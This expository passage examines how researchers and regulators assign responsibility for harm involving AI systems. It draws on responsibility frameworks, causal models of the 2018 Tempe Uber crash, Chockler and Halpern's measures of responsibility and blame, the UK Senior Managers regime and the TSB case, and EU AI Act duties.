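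Delegation makes it harder to see who controls a vote. Many DAOs let token holders pass their votes to delegates, who follow the proposals for them. Delegates can control many votes without owning the tokens, so they may lose little from a bad decision. Feichtinger and colleagues warn that bribing delegates could be cheaper than bribing the owners, though they count a delegate's public reputation as one deterrent.

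The blockchain identifies a delegate only by an address. If an AI agent controlled that address, its votes would look the same on the ledger as a person's, and the deterrent would work only if members knew who ran the agent. A DAO that wanted to accept AI delegates could require each one to register an operator, and could give members a way to question the operator about the agent's votes.

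## How can a model assign responsibility when an AI system contributes to harm?

The notations above set out what people and programs may decide. After a decision causes harm, an investigator also needs to know who is responsible for it, and in what sense. Suppose a newly retrained model at the benefits office scores a claim at 0.86, partly because the claimant, who is in hospital, is not answering letters. The caseworker proposes suspending her £700 a month without first telephoning her. The team manager approves the suspension, the payments stop while she is still in hospital, and the claimant loses her flat.

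The software, the supplier, the analytics unit and two members of staff all contributed. When many people contribute to an outcome, it can be hard even in principle to say which of them is responsible. The political scientist Dennis Thompson named this the problem of many hands in 1980. Two groups of researchers have used diagrams to tackle it. One group separates the meanings of "responsible" and draws them as labelled arrows. The other also writes equations to work out whose conduct could have changed the result.

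### Four senses of "responsible"

Porter, Ryan and colleagues based their framework in *Unravelling Responsibility for AI* (2023) on the sentence "Actor A is responsible for Occurrence O", and revised the framework in 2025. An actor can be an AI-based system, an individual human or an institution, such as a company or a regulator. An occurrence can be a decision, an action, an omission or a consequence. The framework marks an AI system's decisions, actions and omissions with an asterisk, so the score of 0.86 would have one and the manager's approval would not.

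The words "is responsible for" then have four possible senses, which the framework adapts from the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart.

| Sense | Meaning | A question about the lost flat |
|---|---|---|
| Causal | A is a cause of O, though perhaps not the only or the main one | Did the retrained model help to bring about the suspension? |
| Role | A's role carries a task, a moral duty or a legal duty | Whose job was it to find out that the claimant was in hospital? |
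| Legal liability | A court can punish A or make A pay | Did somebody breach a legal duty to the claimant, and did that cause her loss? |
| Moral | O is A's own voluntary doing (*attributability*), or A also fell short of a duty or an expected standard and deserves blame (*accountability*) | Could the manager have refused, and could she have foreseen the harm? |

Moral accountability here means deserving blame, not owing an account to a forum, so "blameworthy" is a safer word for it.

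For causal responsibility, Porter and colleagues suggest the NESS test from legal theory. Under this test, a cause is a necessary element of a set of conditions that were together sufficient for the outcome. The score, the proposal and the approval were together enough to stop the claimant's money, but no two of them would have been enough, so all three are causes.

In their scheme, being a cause is necessary but not sufficient for either legal liability or moral responsibility. An investigator can therefore trace the causes first, then look for duties, and only then consider liability and blame. The law doesn't always follow this order. An employer may be vicariously liable for an employee's wrong, and the York researchers accept in related work that this requires no causal contribution from the employer. The framework also leaves out public law, which governs how public bodies behave. Both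 gaps matter to a council because it is an employer and a public body.

An actor is responsible in the moral sense only if they were a cause of what happened, could in practice have done otherwise, and could have foreseen the consequences. Porter and colleagues illustrate these conditions with an invented collision at sea. A crewless ship loses its connection to a remote operator on shore and switches to autonomous control. Its cameras are covered in salt, so its software fails to recognise another vessel, and several of that vessel's crew die in the collision. The operator could not send a steering command, so they are not morally responsible for failing to send one. If they could have raised an alarm and did not, that is a separate omission for which they may well be to blame. The method is useful largely because it splits a vague charge, such as "failed to prevent the collision", into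 occurrences specific enough to judge.

Legal liability may still fall on a different party, because it depends partly on what a claimant can prove. A lawyer for the dead sailors' families, for example, might sue over the cameras because tracing the software's failure to a person or company could be extremely complicated.

### Tasks without duties

Porter and colleagues assume that an AI system can be a cause and can have tasks, but can have no legal or moral duties and so cannot be liable or blameworthy. They rule out legal duties because no legal system treats AI systems as persons, and moral duties because an AI system cannot choose not to act as it does, so its actions are not voluntary. They accept that companies can have moral duties, because a company's moral agency comes from its human members. They also warn that institutions could play down their own responsibility by talking about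 "transferring" it to a machine.

Kacianka, Ibrahim and Pretschner (2020) argue instead, in *Expressing Accountability Patterns using Structural Causal Models*, that some machines have enough freedom of action to make accountability both necessary and meaningful. If a machine is automatic and fully predictable, the blame lies with whoever built or operated it, and engineers need only find the fault. An autonomous machine makes decisions that nobody specified, so it can be the agent in an accountability relationship, as long as the principal who receives the account is a person or a body with legal standing. In their reading of a fatal crash involving a self-driving Uber car, the car is the agent, its video and log data are the account, and Uber's decision to stop its fleet is the sanction.

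The York researchers' legal and moral premises are both open to serious objections. The legal premise describes current law, which legislatures could change, as they did when they made companies legal persons. The moral premise relies on voluntary choice, but Lindberg required only some discretion, which a car that selects its own manoeuvres arguably has.

As with Neam's orchestrator, the difficulty is how to sanction the machine. Uber lost money and testing time when its fleet was stopped, but this did not penalise the car. An evicted claimant wants compensation and perhaps an apology, and software can provide neither unless somebody first gives it funds. The 2020 argument is a good reason to build AI systems whose logs can be used to explain their behaviour, but a weaker reason to end an inquiry without looking beyond the machine. In their later work, Kacianka and Pretschner restrict accountability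 to natural and legal persons.

### The Tempe collision

On 18 March 2018, in Tempe, Arizona, a test car from Uber's self-driving division killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road. The car was a Volvo to which Uber had added an automated driving system. Uber's software kept changing its classification of Herzberg and lost the information about her path each time, so it could not predict where she was going and did not warn the driver in time. Uber had switched off Volvo's collision-avoidance system. The safety driver, whose job was to take over in an emergency, was not watching the road.

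*What's my role?* (Ryan, Porter and colleagues, 2024) models this crash in two stages. The first diagram shows who had which role beforehand. Boxes stand for tasks and other occurrences, document symbols for resources such as a warning, and arrows show who is responsible for what, who uses what and who is subordinate to whom. The diagram shows Uber as subordinate to the regulator, although Uber's safety assessment was voluntary. The driving system has the task of producing a warning, which the driver uses when she intervenes.

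The analysts then go through the boxes with a list of guidewords, an idea they borrow from hazard studies in engineering. Each word prompts a question about how a task might go wrong. Four of them fit the benefits office as follows:

- *missing*: nobody has the job of stopping the software after a faulty update;
- *late*: the claimant's notice arrives after her rent is due;
- *overloaded*: one caseworker has to check all 400 recommendations while her colleagues are away;
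- *misassigned*: the team manager has to judge whether a retrained model is sound, although she has no training in statistics.

Other guidewords cover tasks that somebody does only partly, does wrongly, or duplicates.

In the second diagram, the guidewords describe what actually went wrong and new labels replace many of the old ones on the arrows.

| Actor | Task or obligation | Arrow before | Guideword | Arrow after |
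|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uber | Ensure a just safety culture | Moral obligation | Insufficient | Morally attributable |
| Uber | Analyse the risks of an experimental system | Task | Insufficient | Causal |
| Driving system | Warn of a collision | Task | Late | Causal |
| Safety driver | Watch for possible collisions | Task | Insufficient | Blameworthy |

The driver also has a new box, "Endangerment", with an arrow for criminal liability, because she pleaded guilty to that charge. Prosecutors had said in 2019 that Uber was not criminally liable. Uber settled the civil case with Herzberg's family out of court without admitting liability.

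Ryan and colleagues also list the legal results of some of the crash investigators' findings. They classify seven of these findings as causal contributions. One concerns the driver, one the regulators and lawmakers, and one the pedestrian, who crossed where it was illegal. The other four concern Uber: its limited monitoring of the driver's attention, its poor risk analysis, the deactivated braking and its weak safety culture. For all four of Uber's contributions, they list liability as "not tested". They call the settlement a missed opportunity to test questions of civil liability in court.

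Someone in the driver's position can become what researchers call a *liability sink*, a person who absorbs the legal liability for an AI system's failure because they were the nearest human and the easiest to sue. They can also become a *moral crumple zone*, a person who absorbs the blame, much as the front of a car absorbs an impact. Neither term implies that the person is innocent. Porter and colleagues accept that the driver was negligent, but object that she alone was held criminally liable despite well-documented engineering failures.

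Their criteria for assigning a role help explain how she ended up in that position. A role should be clear, suited to its context, achievable with the support available, and compatible with the person's other duties. Uber expected one person to stay alert for long periods while monitoring a system that usually worked. It underestimated *automation complacency*, people's tendency to pay less attention to a machine they trust. The late warning then left her with less time to act. The driver still had a duty to watch the road, but Uber had made it harder to perform.

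In the second diagram, Ryan and colleagues give Uber moral responsibility for its safety culture but only causal responsibility for its risk analysis. They reason that Uber was under great pressure to deliver, so the poor analysis may not have been voluntary. Assigning only causal responsibility is hard to defend, because some of that pressure came from inside the company, where people feared for its survival and staff felt unable to raise safety concerns. An individual engineer could fairly cite this internal pressure as an excuse, but Uber as a whole has a weaker claim to do so because its own people created it. The diagram cannot show this difference because it has one symbol for the entire company.

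### Finding gaps before anyone is hurt

Ryan and colleagues built the second diagram knowing how the crash had happened. To see whether the method could find problems in advance, they applied it to a medical tool they were developing. The tool predicts whether a patient with type 2 diabetes has a high or low risk of a related condition, or of an event such as a heart attack, within six months. A clinician consults it as an independent second opinion and may disregard it.

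The model covers development as well as use, so it includes the people who made the training data. These were unknown staff at many clinics, who had entered patient records over many years. The diagram shows them as a single figure labelled "1..N", meaning any number of people, and gives software suppliers the same label. This is the problem of many hands again, and the diagram shows where it occurs but does not solve it.

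Drawing the model exposed several gaps:

- Nobody was responsible for producing guidance on good practice in developing such tools, because no established guidance for AI in medical devices existed.
- Nobody had the task of checking the software libraries used in development, although a bug in one could affect a prediction years later.
- The training data had missing values and included too few patients from some groups. The developer could compensate for part of this, but the lack of data from those groups would be hard to correct.
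- The tool lists the facts that most influenced each prediction, such as body mass index. Some of them might have much the same influence on a "high" prediction as on a "low" one, which would tell the clinician little.

The most useful result is that the proposed remedies, though each is sensible by itself, together give a busy clinician much extra work and make her the last safeguard against errors that other people introduced. In a printed extract of the analysis, four of the seven problems have a remedy that includes giving priority to the clinician's own expertise. Other remedies include talking to the patient, following up over time and consulting the tool's explanations. Ryan and colleagues recognise that the tool may increase her burden of risk and turn her into a liability sink.

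The remedies also partly rely on one another, which an analyst who read only one row at a time would miss. "Use explainability" is a remedy for four of the seven problems, but according to another entry, the explanations may offer limited insight.

So the method can find unassigned tasks and accumulating burdens, but no one knows whether filling the gaps prevents harm. Ryan and colleagues have so far relied on expert and peer review to validate it. They point out that a fuller test would need a real accident, which nobody could ethically arrange.

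### Causes as equations

The York arrows are informal, and the analyst decides which of them say "causal". Kacianka and Pretschner instead derive causal claims from a structural causal model, the kind of diagram in which a missing arrow means no direct influence. Formally, the model is *M* = (𝒰, 𝒱, ℱ):

- 𝒰 is the set of *exogenous* variables, whose causes lie outside the model;
- 𝒱 is the set of *endogenous* variables, which the model explains;
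- ℱ is a set of functions, one for each endogenous variable, which gives its value from the values of the others.

An arrow runs from one variable to another if the second one's function uses the first. In the benefits office, let *r* be true if the software recommends suspension, *c* if the caseworker proposes it, *m* if the manager approves it and *x* if the payment stops. For a £700 payment,

*x* = *r* ∧ *c* ∧ *m*,

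where ∧ means "and". The equation works in one direction only. If the manager withholds her approval, the payment continues, but if a computer fault stops the payment, this does not mean that she approved anything. To test a "what if", the analyst sets one variable by hand and recalculates the rest.

Definitions of accountability become patterns to look for in the diagram. In the pattern for Lindberg's definition, an arrow runs from an agent's action to an effect, possibly through a mediator, such as power steering that turns a driver's movement into an angle of the wheels. Another arrow runs from the agent's action to the principal. No arrow leaves the principal, because questioning the agent happens outside the technical system.

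The RACI pattern adds an accountable person whose instructions influence the person doing the task, a node for discussion with the people consulted, and arrows to the people informed. It has no principal, so the causal model still lacks the forum that was missing from the matrix.

### Three ways to control one car

Kacianka and Pretschner use the Tempe car to compare three possible designs. Every variable is either true or false:

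- *U* is true if Uber intervenes, through its software or by disabling the brake;
- *V* is true if Volvo has enabled its emergency brake;
- *D* is true if the driver tries to change the car's course;
- *S* and *E* are true if the software and the emergency brake, respectively, try to do so;
- *T* is true if the car takes evasive action;
- *P* is true if it hits the pedestrian, so *P* = ¬*T*, where ¬ means "not".

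In every design, the emergency brake works only if Volvo has enabled it and Uber has not intervened: *E* = *V* ∧ ¬*U*. The designs differ in what the driver can do. The symbol ∨ means "or".

| Design | Software | Evasive action |
|---|---|---|
| The driver can take over at any time | *S* = *U* | *T* = *S* ∨ *E* ∨ *D* |
| The driver's input passes through the software | *S* = *U* ∨ *D* | *T* = *S* ∨ *E* |
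| The driver has no influence | *S* = *U* | *T* = *S* ∨ *E* |

If *U*, *V* and *D* are all false, then *T* is false and the car hits the pedestrian in every design. If *D* were true instead, the car would swerve or brake in the first two designs and the pedestrian would survive, so the driver's inaction was a cause of her death. In the third design, changing *D* has no effect because no chain of arrows leads from *D* to *P*. The driver therefore cannot be accountable for the collision under Lindberg's definition, or any other that requires the accountable person to have been a cause.

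This result strongly favors anyone whose employer has put them in a seat with no working controls, but it applies only to the outcome in the model. The same driver could still be accountable for falsifying her hours, and vicarious liability does not require such a path.

Kacianka and Pretschner find the third design attractive for accountability because it leaves Uber as the only candidate for responsibility. They add that the other two might appeal in practice because, with a human in the loop, the technical system can make wrong decisions without the manufacturer being clearly accountable. A company could therefore add a human supervisor who makes the company's part in any harm harder to establish without making the system safer.

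Missing paths also affect what an organisation needs to log. If the diagram shows that a fact has no influence on the outcome, the organisation can justify not recording it, which saves storage and protects privacy. The council might leave out claimants' religion for this reason. But the missing path is the modeller's assumption, and a learned model's output might still depend on religion indirectly, through names or postcodes. Without data on religion, the council would find it hard to discover the mistake.

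#### One variable for Uber

Under the equations for all three designs, the car can hit the pedestrian only if Volvo never enabled its brake. This doesn't fit the real case in Tempe, where Uber had turned off the Volvo's collision-avoidance system. When *U* is true, Uber's software tries to avoid the pedestrian and Volvo's brake is off. A collision requires *S* to be false, so *U* must be false too. The brake then depends entirely on Volvo, so a collision also requires *V* to be false.

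The trouble arises because one variable stands for two of Uber's decisions. Let *U*₁ be true if Uber's software tries to avoid the pedestrian, and *U*₂ if Uber switches off Volvo's brake. Then *S* = *U*₁ and *E* = *V* ∧ ¬*U*₂. The crash under the first design now has *U*₁ and *D* false and *U*₂ and *V* true. Reversing any one of *U*₁, *U*₂ or *D* saves the pedestrian, provided that Volvo's brake would have worked, as Volvo claimed. Reversing *V* makes no difference. The diagram still has a path from Volvo to the collision, but Volvo did not cause this crash.

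Kacianka and Pretschner say that their example is highly simplified and that companies are far more complex than one variable. But the simplification also shifts part of the cause from Uber to Volvo, in addition to losing detail.

### How much of a cause?

A causal model of this kind sorts people into causes and non-causes. Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, wanted a finer measure. Let *k* be the smallest number of other things that would have to change before the outcome depended on one person's act alone. That person's *degree of responsibility* is then

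1/(*k* + 1),

and it is 0 if the act was not a cause. Responsibility here is purely causal, so it corresponds to the first of the York senses.

Their main example is an election with 11 voters. If a candidate wins 6–5, any one of the six supporters could have reversed the result, so *k* = 0 and each scores 1. If the candidate wins 11–0, five other people would have to switch before one voter could change the result, so *k* = 5 and each voter scores 1/6. In a 1001–0 win, each voter scores 1/501. The scores add up to 6 in the first case and 11/6 in the second, so they are not shares of a whole and a court could not use them directly to divide compensation.

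For the claimant who lost her flat, *x* = *r* ∧ *c* ∧ *m*. Reversing any one of the three would have kept her payments going, so the software's recommendation, the caseworker's proposal and the manager's approval each score 1. If a panel of three deciding by majority vote had replaced the manager and unanimously approved the suspension, each member would score only 1/2, because one other member would have to switch before a single vote became decisive. Enlarging a committee is therefore an easy way to lower each member's score, even if no member reads the file more carefully than the manager did.

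Now suppose that the council, to save time, lets a suspension take effect unless the manager objects within five days. Let *o* be true if she objects. The rule becomes

*x* = *r* ∧ *c* ∧ ¬*o*.

The manager never opens the message, and the payment stops. An objection would have prevented this, so Chockler and Halpern's measure assigns her silence a responsibility of 1, the same as her signature under the old rule. It would also assign 1 to a manager who studied the file for an hour and approved in good faith. Chockler and Halpern deliberately left out intentions, which they say moral judgement needs. In the York notation, the silence would be an omission and the signature would be a decision. An investigator would then ask whether the manager could have objected and what she could have foreseen.

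A second measure, the *degree of blame*, accounts for what the person knew. It is the average degree of responsibility over all the situations the person thought possible beforehand, weighted by how likely they thought each one was. Chockler and Halpern imagine a firing squad of ten marksmen. Only one has live bullets, and none of them knows which one. The marksman with live bullets has a degree of responsibility of 1 for the death, and the other nine have 0. But if each believes that all ten are equally likely to have the live bullets, every marksman has a degree of blame of 1/10.

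Suppose the manager believed that one suspension in 50 leads to a claimant losing her home, and that in those cases the manager's approval would be decisive. The manager's degree of blame is then 0.02. If the file mentioned the hospital stay, she arguably should have known that the risk for this claimant was about one in four, which raises the figure to 0.25. Chockler and Halpern note that legal theories differ over whether to use what a person knew or what they ought to have known. Anyone applying the formula has to make that choice explicitly, and the probabilities they use will often be guesses.

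### Who draws the model?

All of these results depend on the diagram, so the same events can produce different scores. Chockler and Halpern show this with two children, Suzy and Billy, who throw rocks at a bottle. Both aim perfectly, but Suzy's rock arrives first and breaks it. If the model includes only the two throws and the bottle, each child is a cause and scores 1/2. If the model also includes whose rock hit, Suzy scores 1 and Billy 0. If the analyst then rules out the unnatural case in which Billy throws perfectly and misses, Suzy's score falls back to 1/2.

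The same thing happens to Volvo. When the model has one variable for Uber, and *U*, *V* and *D* are all false, Uber, Volvo and the driver each score 1. When Uber has two variables, its two decisions and the driver's inattention still score 1, but Volvo scores 0.

Halpern (2014), in *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame*, accepts that there may be no "right" model and regards this as an advantage, because people who disagree about a cause can argue about which model represents the world better instead of what "cause" means. Lawyers already do this informally. This defence works well in a courtroom, where each side can present its own model, but it is weaker in a benefits office, where the council produces the only model and the claimant may never see it.

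Little is known about how far independent analysts would agree, and the two groups' treatments of the Tempe collision give some reason for doubt. Ryan and colleagues list contributions by the driver, Uber, the regulator and the pedestrian, but none by Volvo. Kacianka and Pretschner model Uber, Volvo and the driver, but leave out the regulator. Their different purposes may explain much of this, but someone who read only one of the diagrams would still see a different set of parties who may be responsible. Kacianka and colleagues call such modelling "highly subjective" and note that even the principal in the Uber case could be Uber, the safety driver or a regulator, depending on how one models it. Ryan and colleagues likewise say that judgements about who is morally responsible may be subjective and that their method needs better criteria.

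Software can check a finished diagram for internal faults. In *Formalised responsibility modelling for automated socio-technical systems analysis*, Simpson (2017) gave an earlier form of responsibility modelling a defined meaning and built a tool that finds overloaded actors and responsibilities that nobody holds. Simpson also studied how seven people drew their own models. A group that small can reveal where modellers struggle, but not how often they agree.

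An organisation can divide the single box that represents a company into separate roles. Ryan and colleagues drew Uber as one institution because public documents did not name the individuals concerned, and Porter and colleagues recommend starting with the institution when nobody knows who within it acted. The council is better placed because it can question its supplier before anything goes wrong. Its contract could require the supplier to state which role selects the training data, which tests each new version and which approves its release. The diagram would then have three boxes, and the council could apply the guidewords to each. If the same person held all three roles, the council would know that nobody at the supplier was checking her work.

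## What must organisations write down by law about who decides?

In a few fields, regulators require organisations to write down who decides, much as a council can use a contract to make its supplier name the person who approves each model. The most developed example is British finance's Senior Managers and Certification Regime, which has applied to banks since March 2016 and now covers insurers and most other financial firms. Two regulators run it: the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), which supervises the soundness of banks and insurers, and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which supervises how firms behave.

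The regime was a response to the 2008 financial crisis. A parliamentary commission concluded that "a buck that does not stop with an individual stops nowhere", after finding that senior bankers had avoided accountability by claiming ignorance or pointing to collective decisions (PRA, *Evaluation of the Senior Managers and Certification Regime*, 2020).

### Statements and maps

Each senior manager has a Statement of Responsibilities, which sets out that person's duties. The firm also produces a Management Responsibilities Map, a single document describing its management and governance arrangements.

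The regulators fix part of the content. Each senior post comes with certain duties. For example, the head of operations is responsible for the firm's internal operations and technology. The regulators also list Prescribed Responsibilities, such as outsourcing and whistleblowing, which the firm must divide among its senior managers.

This list helps prevent missing rows, though a duty that isn't on it can still go unassigned. The council could leave appeals out of its responsibility matrix, but a bank can't leave out outsourcing because it is on the list. Each prescribed responsibility *d* must have at least one senior manager, so the set of holders *h*(*d*) can never be empty. RACI would require exactly one holder, whereas the regime allows several. TLT's *FCA finalises Phase 1 SM&CR reforms* reports that the FCA is adding guidance on when a firm may split a responsibility.

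The regime also deals with absence, which the matrix did not. Under the rule that the PRA described in 2020, someone could cover an unexpected, temporary vacancy for up to 12 weeks without the regulators' approval. Senior managers can also delegate, but they must take reasonable steps both when delegating and to keep their part of the business under control. The regulator can question them about those steps and fine them, which gives the regime the forum that RACI lacks.

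### What the PRA found in 2020

The PRA surveyed 140 firms and their senior managers, and about 120 firms replied. Of those who answered, 94% of senior managers and 96% of firms said the regime had changed behaviour in the industry for the better. These firms were telling their own supervisor what they thought of its rules, and the PRA itself advised caution for that reason. Reid, in *Evaluating the outcomes of SMCR*, objected that the sample covered less than 10% of some 1,500 institutions, but that is a smaller problem, because a balanced sample of 120 is not especially small.

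The PRA also had figures that did not depend on opinion:

- In about four and a half years, firms notified it of 16 breaches of the conduct rules by senior managers, although there were roughly 7,850 senior management posts.
- It had opened investigations into 26 individuals since January 2016.
- Firms reported nearly 400 events between 2014 and 2018 that led them to cut someone's variable pay, but the data did not confirm that the regime had added to such cuts.

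The PRA called the number of notifications modest, but found it hard to say what number would be right. Sixteen notifications could mean that senior managers behave well or that firms are reluctant to report those who don't.

An independent survey by the Banking Standards Board found that 66% of bank employees in 2019 thought their leaders took responsibility, especially when things went wrong, up from 58% in 2016. The increase is encouraging, but the survey had no comparison group and covered a widening population.

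There is less evidence about the documents themselves. Some firms mentioned better handovers between senior staff and clearer board responsibilities. About 70% of the PRA's supervisors said the regime had helped them hold individuals to account, and in their letters to firms they increasingly asked which senior manager would deal with a given risk. A list of names is useful for that purpose even if nobody has checked that the people on it make the decisions.

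### The TSB case

In April 2018 TSB, a bank with about 5.2 million customers, moved its systems from a platform run by Lloyds, its former parent, to one built by SABIS, the IT arm of TSB's Spanish owner, Sabadell. The data transferred successfully, but online, telephone and mobile banking failed and all 550 branches had problems. Five years later the Prudential Regulation Authority fined Carlos Abarca, TSB's chief information officer during the move, £81,620, reduced from £116,600 because he agreed to settle.

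The PRA's *Final Notice* (2023) shows how many documents had named him:

| Document | What it gave Abarca |
|---|---|
| Statement of Responsibilities | Designing and managing the migration, and accountability for the bank's IT |
| Management Responsibilities Map | Accountability for building the migration programme and carrying it out effectively |
| Risk register | Ownership of the risk that migration would make the bank's operations unstable |
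| Split of the outsourcing responsibility | The relationship with SABIS |

Abarca shared responsibility for outsourcing with another senior manager. This did not weaken the PRA's case, because the failings concerned SABIS, which their division of responsibilities assigned to Abarca. The map also made each member of the executive committee "ultimately accountable" for their own department's part in the migration, even where they had delegated it.

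None of these entries gave Abarca the right to start the migration. The board had delegated that approval to a sub-committee, which could authorise an "Executive Gold Team" to go ahead. The PRA fined him for the assurance on which those bodies relied, and it reconstructed that assurance step by step:

1. SABIS depended on 85 other companies, with which TSB had no direct contracts for this work. It regarded four of them as critical.
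2. On 5 April, SABIS wrote to Abarca that it was confident the platform was ready. Some tests were unfinished, and the letter referred to confirmations from the critical suppliers that it had received or expected to receive.
3. A memo of 972 pages, dated 14 April, recommended the migration. In it, Abarca attested that SABIS was ready and that he was satisfied with its letter. Neither his attestation nor any of the board's papers included the letter itself.
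4. The board received the memo on 18 April, and the migration began two days later.

The PRA found that the letter consisted partly of good intentions and expectations, and that the suppliers' statements contained caveats. Abarca had not checked whether SABIS had examined those statements critically, or made sure that TSB formally reassessed SABIS after problems with several services that went live early. The PRA concluded that he had failed to take reasonable steps to ensure that TSB managed its outsourcing properly.

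In Abarca's defence, he was instrumental in postponing the migration from November 2017, outside consultants produced more than 40 reports on the programme, and the PRA accepted that he and the bank never meant to migrate before they were ready. The PRA therefore fined him for checking too little, which is much less serious than recklessness. He also did not take the whole penalty, as a *liability sink* would, because the PRA had already fined TSB £27 million, reduced to £18.9 million on settlement.

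The PRA could see from the written allocation whom to question. The allocation was much less useful for judging the answer, because "accountable for effective implementation" does not specify how closely to read a supplier's letter. To judge the answer, the PRA needed the letter, the memo and the attestation. In the terms used for the other notations, TSB's record was legible, hardly evaluable by itself, and auditable only because the bank had kept other papers.

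### Fewer updates

Since 2025 the government and both regulators have been trying to halve the burden of the regime. HM Treasury's consultation response, *Reforming the Senior Managers & Certification Regime* (2026), announced that the government would repeal the detailed statutory provisions on Statements of Responsibilities, though the regulators could still require statements through their own rules. Most respondents supported the change, complaining that they had to update statements for temporary delegations, interim cover and new reporting lines. Some replied that the statutory requirements prevent responsibilities from being diluted.

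The repeal needs an Act of Parliament. The law firm HSF Kramer reports that the Financial Services and Markets Bill, introduced in the House of Lords on 19 May 2026, will carry the reforms that need legislation.

Other changes have already taken effect. According to the FCA's *PS26/6* (2026), most of the first phase started on 24 April 2026, and improvements to reporting followed on 10 July. One change lets firms send the regulators their updates to statements and maps in batches every six months, though TLT advises firms to keep their internal records current.

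This is reasonable for a change of job title but riskier for temporary delegations, which investigators often need to know about. If a bank moved control of a scoring threshold from one executive to another in March and back again in June, the regulator's copy might never show it. The bank's own dated record would then be the only evidence of who controlled the threshold in May.

### Which senior manager answers for AI?

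The regime has no separate senior post for AI. DLA Piper's *FCA and PRA AI Update* reports the FCA's view that in larger firms AI falls under the heads of operations and risk, and that every senior manager must take reasonable steps to control its use in their area.

Suppose a bank uses software like the council's to recommend freezing accounts. The head of operations answers for the system, the head of risk for the controls on it, and the head of retail banking for its effects on customers. All three statements could be accurate even if none of them recorded who chose the threshold for recommending a freeze.

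The FCA has consulted on ways to make this clearer. Foot Anstey's *What FCA wants to see from advisers using AI* lists three: a new prescribed responsibility for AI, an entry for AI in existing statements, or guidance on what reasonable steps would involve. A prescribed responsibility would ensure that someone was named, but in a bank that uses AI in every department, that person would be accountable for AI decisions in all of them. Entries in existing statements seem more useful if they specify who may make particular decisions, such as releasing a new version or switching the system off.

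In January 2026, Parliament's Treasury Committee criticised the regulators' approach in *Artificial intelligence in financial services* (2026). Firms and others had complained of "little practical clarity" about how existing rules apply to AI, according to Mortgage Solutions' *Regulators and govt are not doing enough to manage AI risks* (2026). The committee wanted the FCA to publish practical guidance by the end of the year, including on the level of assurance it expects from senior managers when AI causes harm.

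The FCA published examples of good and poor practice in *AI in financial services* (2026) on 19 October and updated the page on 1 December. National Law Review's *AI in UK Financial Services* summarises them. Some firms had put AI tools into use before deciding who was in charge of them, so there was no clear way to escalate problems or challenge decisions when risks emerged. Adding governance later left gaps in accountability. In better firms, senior managers took reasonable steps to understand the risks in their areas and sought expert help when needed.

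The examples create no new duties. Mondaq's *UK FCA Guidance On AI In Financial Services* (2026) advises firms to be ready to explain who oversees each model from day to day and who is ultimately accountable for deploying it. These are two separate entries in a record, and listing a single "owner" would not distinguish them.

David Rundle, a partner at the law firm BCLP, thought the publication did little to clarify what the regulator expects, according to Investment Week's *BCLP lawyer David Rundle* (2026). His criticism is fair with regard to senior managers, because telling them to take reasonable steps mostly repeats the legal test. The TSB case is more specific, although it did not concern AI. A manager who tells the board that a retrained model is ready, relying on a supplier's letter that mentions unfinished tests, would be doing much the same thing as Abarca.

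In November, Professional Adviser's *FCA warning on agentic AI* (2026) reported the FCA's reminder that firms and their senior managers keep their obligations when they use AI agents. The FCA also plans to develop a framework with industry and AI developers that will cover agents' identity, delegated authority and accountability, according to The Paypers' *FCA sets out AI good and poor practice for UK firms* (2026). Of these, current statements cover delegated authority worst, because they describe people's duties and have no standard place to record what a program may commit the firm to.

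### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 sets duties according to the AI system involved rather than the senior manager responsible. Its strictest duties apply to "high-risk" systems, which include those that public authorities use to grant, reduce or withdraw benefits. The invented council is British, but the Act would cover a similar office in France or Poland.

Article 17 requires the *provider*, the company that develops the system or sells it under its own name, to keep a written quality management system that covers, among other things, design, testing, data management and the reporting of serious incidents. The system must include an accountability framework that sets out the responsibilities of managers and other staff for every item on the article's list. A responsibility matrix with a row for each item would be a natural way to write this, but prose also satisfies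 the Act. The framework covers only the provider's staff, so it need not mention the council's analytics unit, which sets the 0.8 threshold.

Article 14 requires the provider to design the system so that people can oversee it. These people must be able to understand its limits, stay aware of the tendency to rely on it too much, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it safely. Article 26 requires the *deployer*, here the council, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them.

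"Authority" is the most important word for a record of decision rights. Training a caseworker to recognise a bad recommendation does not satisfy the article if she has no right to reject it. The council would also have to decide who may switch the software off, since that row of its matrix was empty. But the article does not say how far the authority must extend, so a caseworker could have full authority over each of the 400 recommendations and none over the threshold that produced them.

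These duties are not yet in force. The Digital Omnibus, an amending law that took effect on 27 July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as benefits decisions, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety law. Until then, nobody can say from experience what a typical accountability framework looks like.

### Developers of the largest models

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025) is voluntary, and developers can use it to show that they comply with the Act. Its chapter on safety and security is for developers of the most capable models, whose failures could cause harm on a large scale, which the Act calls systemic risk. Signatories agree to define who is responsible for four kinds of work:

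- *oversight* of how the company assesses and reduces systemic risks;
- *ownership*, which means managing the risks themselves;
- *support and monitoring* for those who manage them;
- *assurance*, an internal or external check on whether the measures are adequate.

They allocate this work across levels of the company, from the board and executives down to operational teams and any auditors. The division resembles Fama and Jensen's, with ownership as part of decision management, and oversight and assurance as part of decision control. However, the Code lets the developer choose the form of the document. It does not require a rule, such as one in a decision table, specifying who may release a model when the risk owner and the assurance team disagree.

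### A public register

Regulators see most of these documents, but the public does not. By contrast, the UK government publishes online the records that public bodies complete under the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard, a template for describing the algorithmic tools they use. Government policy, not statute, requires central government departments to use the template, while councils can use it voluntarily.

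The template has fields for any supplier involved and the senior person responsible for the tool. Other fields cover how the tool fits into the decision, what information it gives the decision-maker, what people decide or review, what training they need and how someone affected can appeal. In the field on human decisions, the benefits office could write that a caseworker considers each recommendation and a manager must approve suspensions of £500 a month or more. A claimant could read this and learn that a person was supposed to have looked at her case, but a bank's customer cannot learn the equivalent from a Statement of Responsibilities.

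The answers are free text, so an office could also write "a human is always in the loop", and the reader would learn nothing from it. The fields about the human decision don't cover who set the threshold.

| Instrument | Required form | Can two organisations' documents be compared? | Who outside can test them? |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK statements and maps | Prose, with some responsibilities fixed by the regulators | By the regulators, at least on the prescribed responsibilities | The regulators, who can demand evidence |
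| AI Act accountability framework | Written policies in any notation or none | Roughly, because the Act fixes the topics but not the layout | National authorities, on request |
| Code of Practice | Prose on four kinds of responsibility | By the EU's AI Office, again only roughly | The AI Office; the public may see a summary |
| UK transparency record | A template with free-text answers | By anyone, field by field | Anyone can read it, but without the logs behind it |

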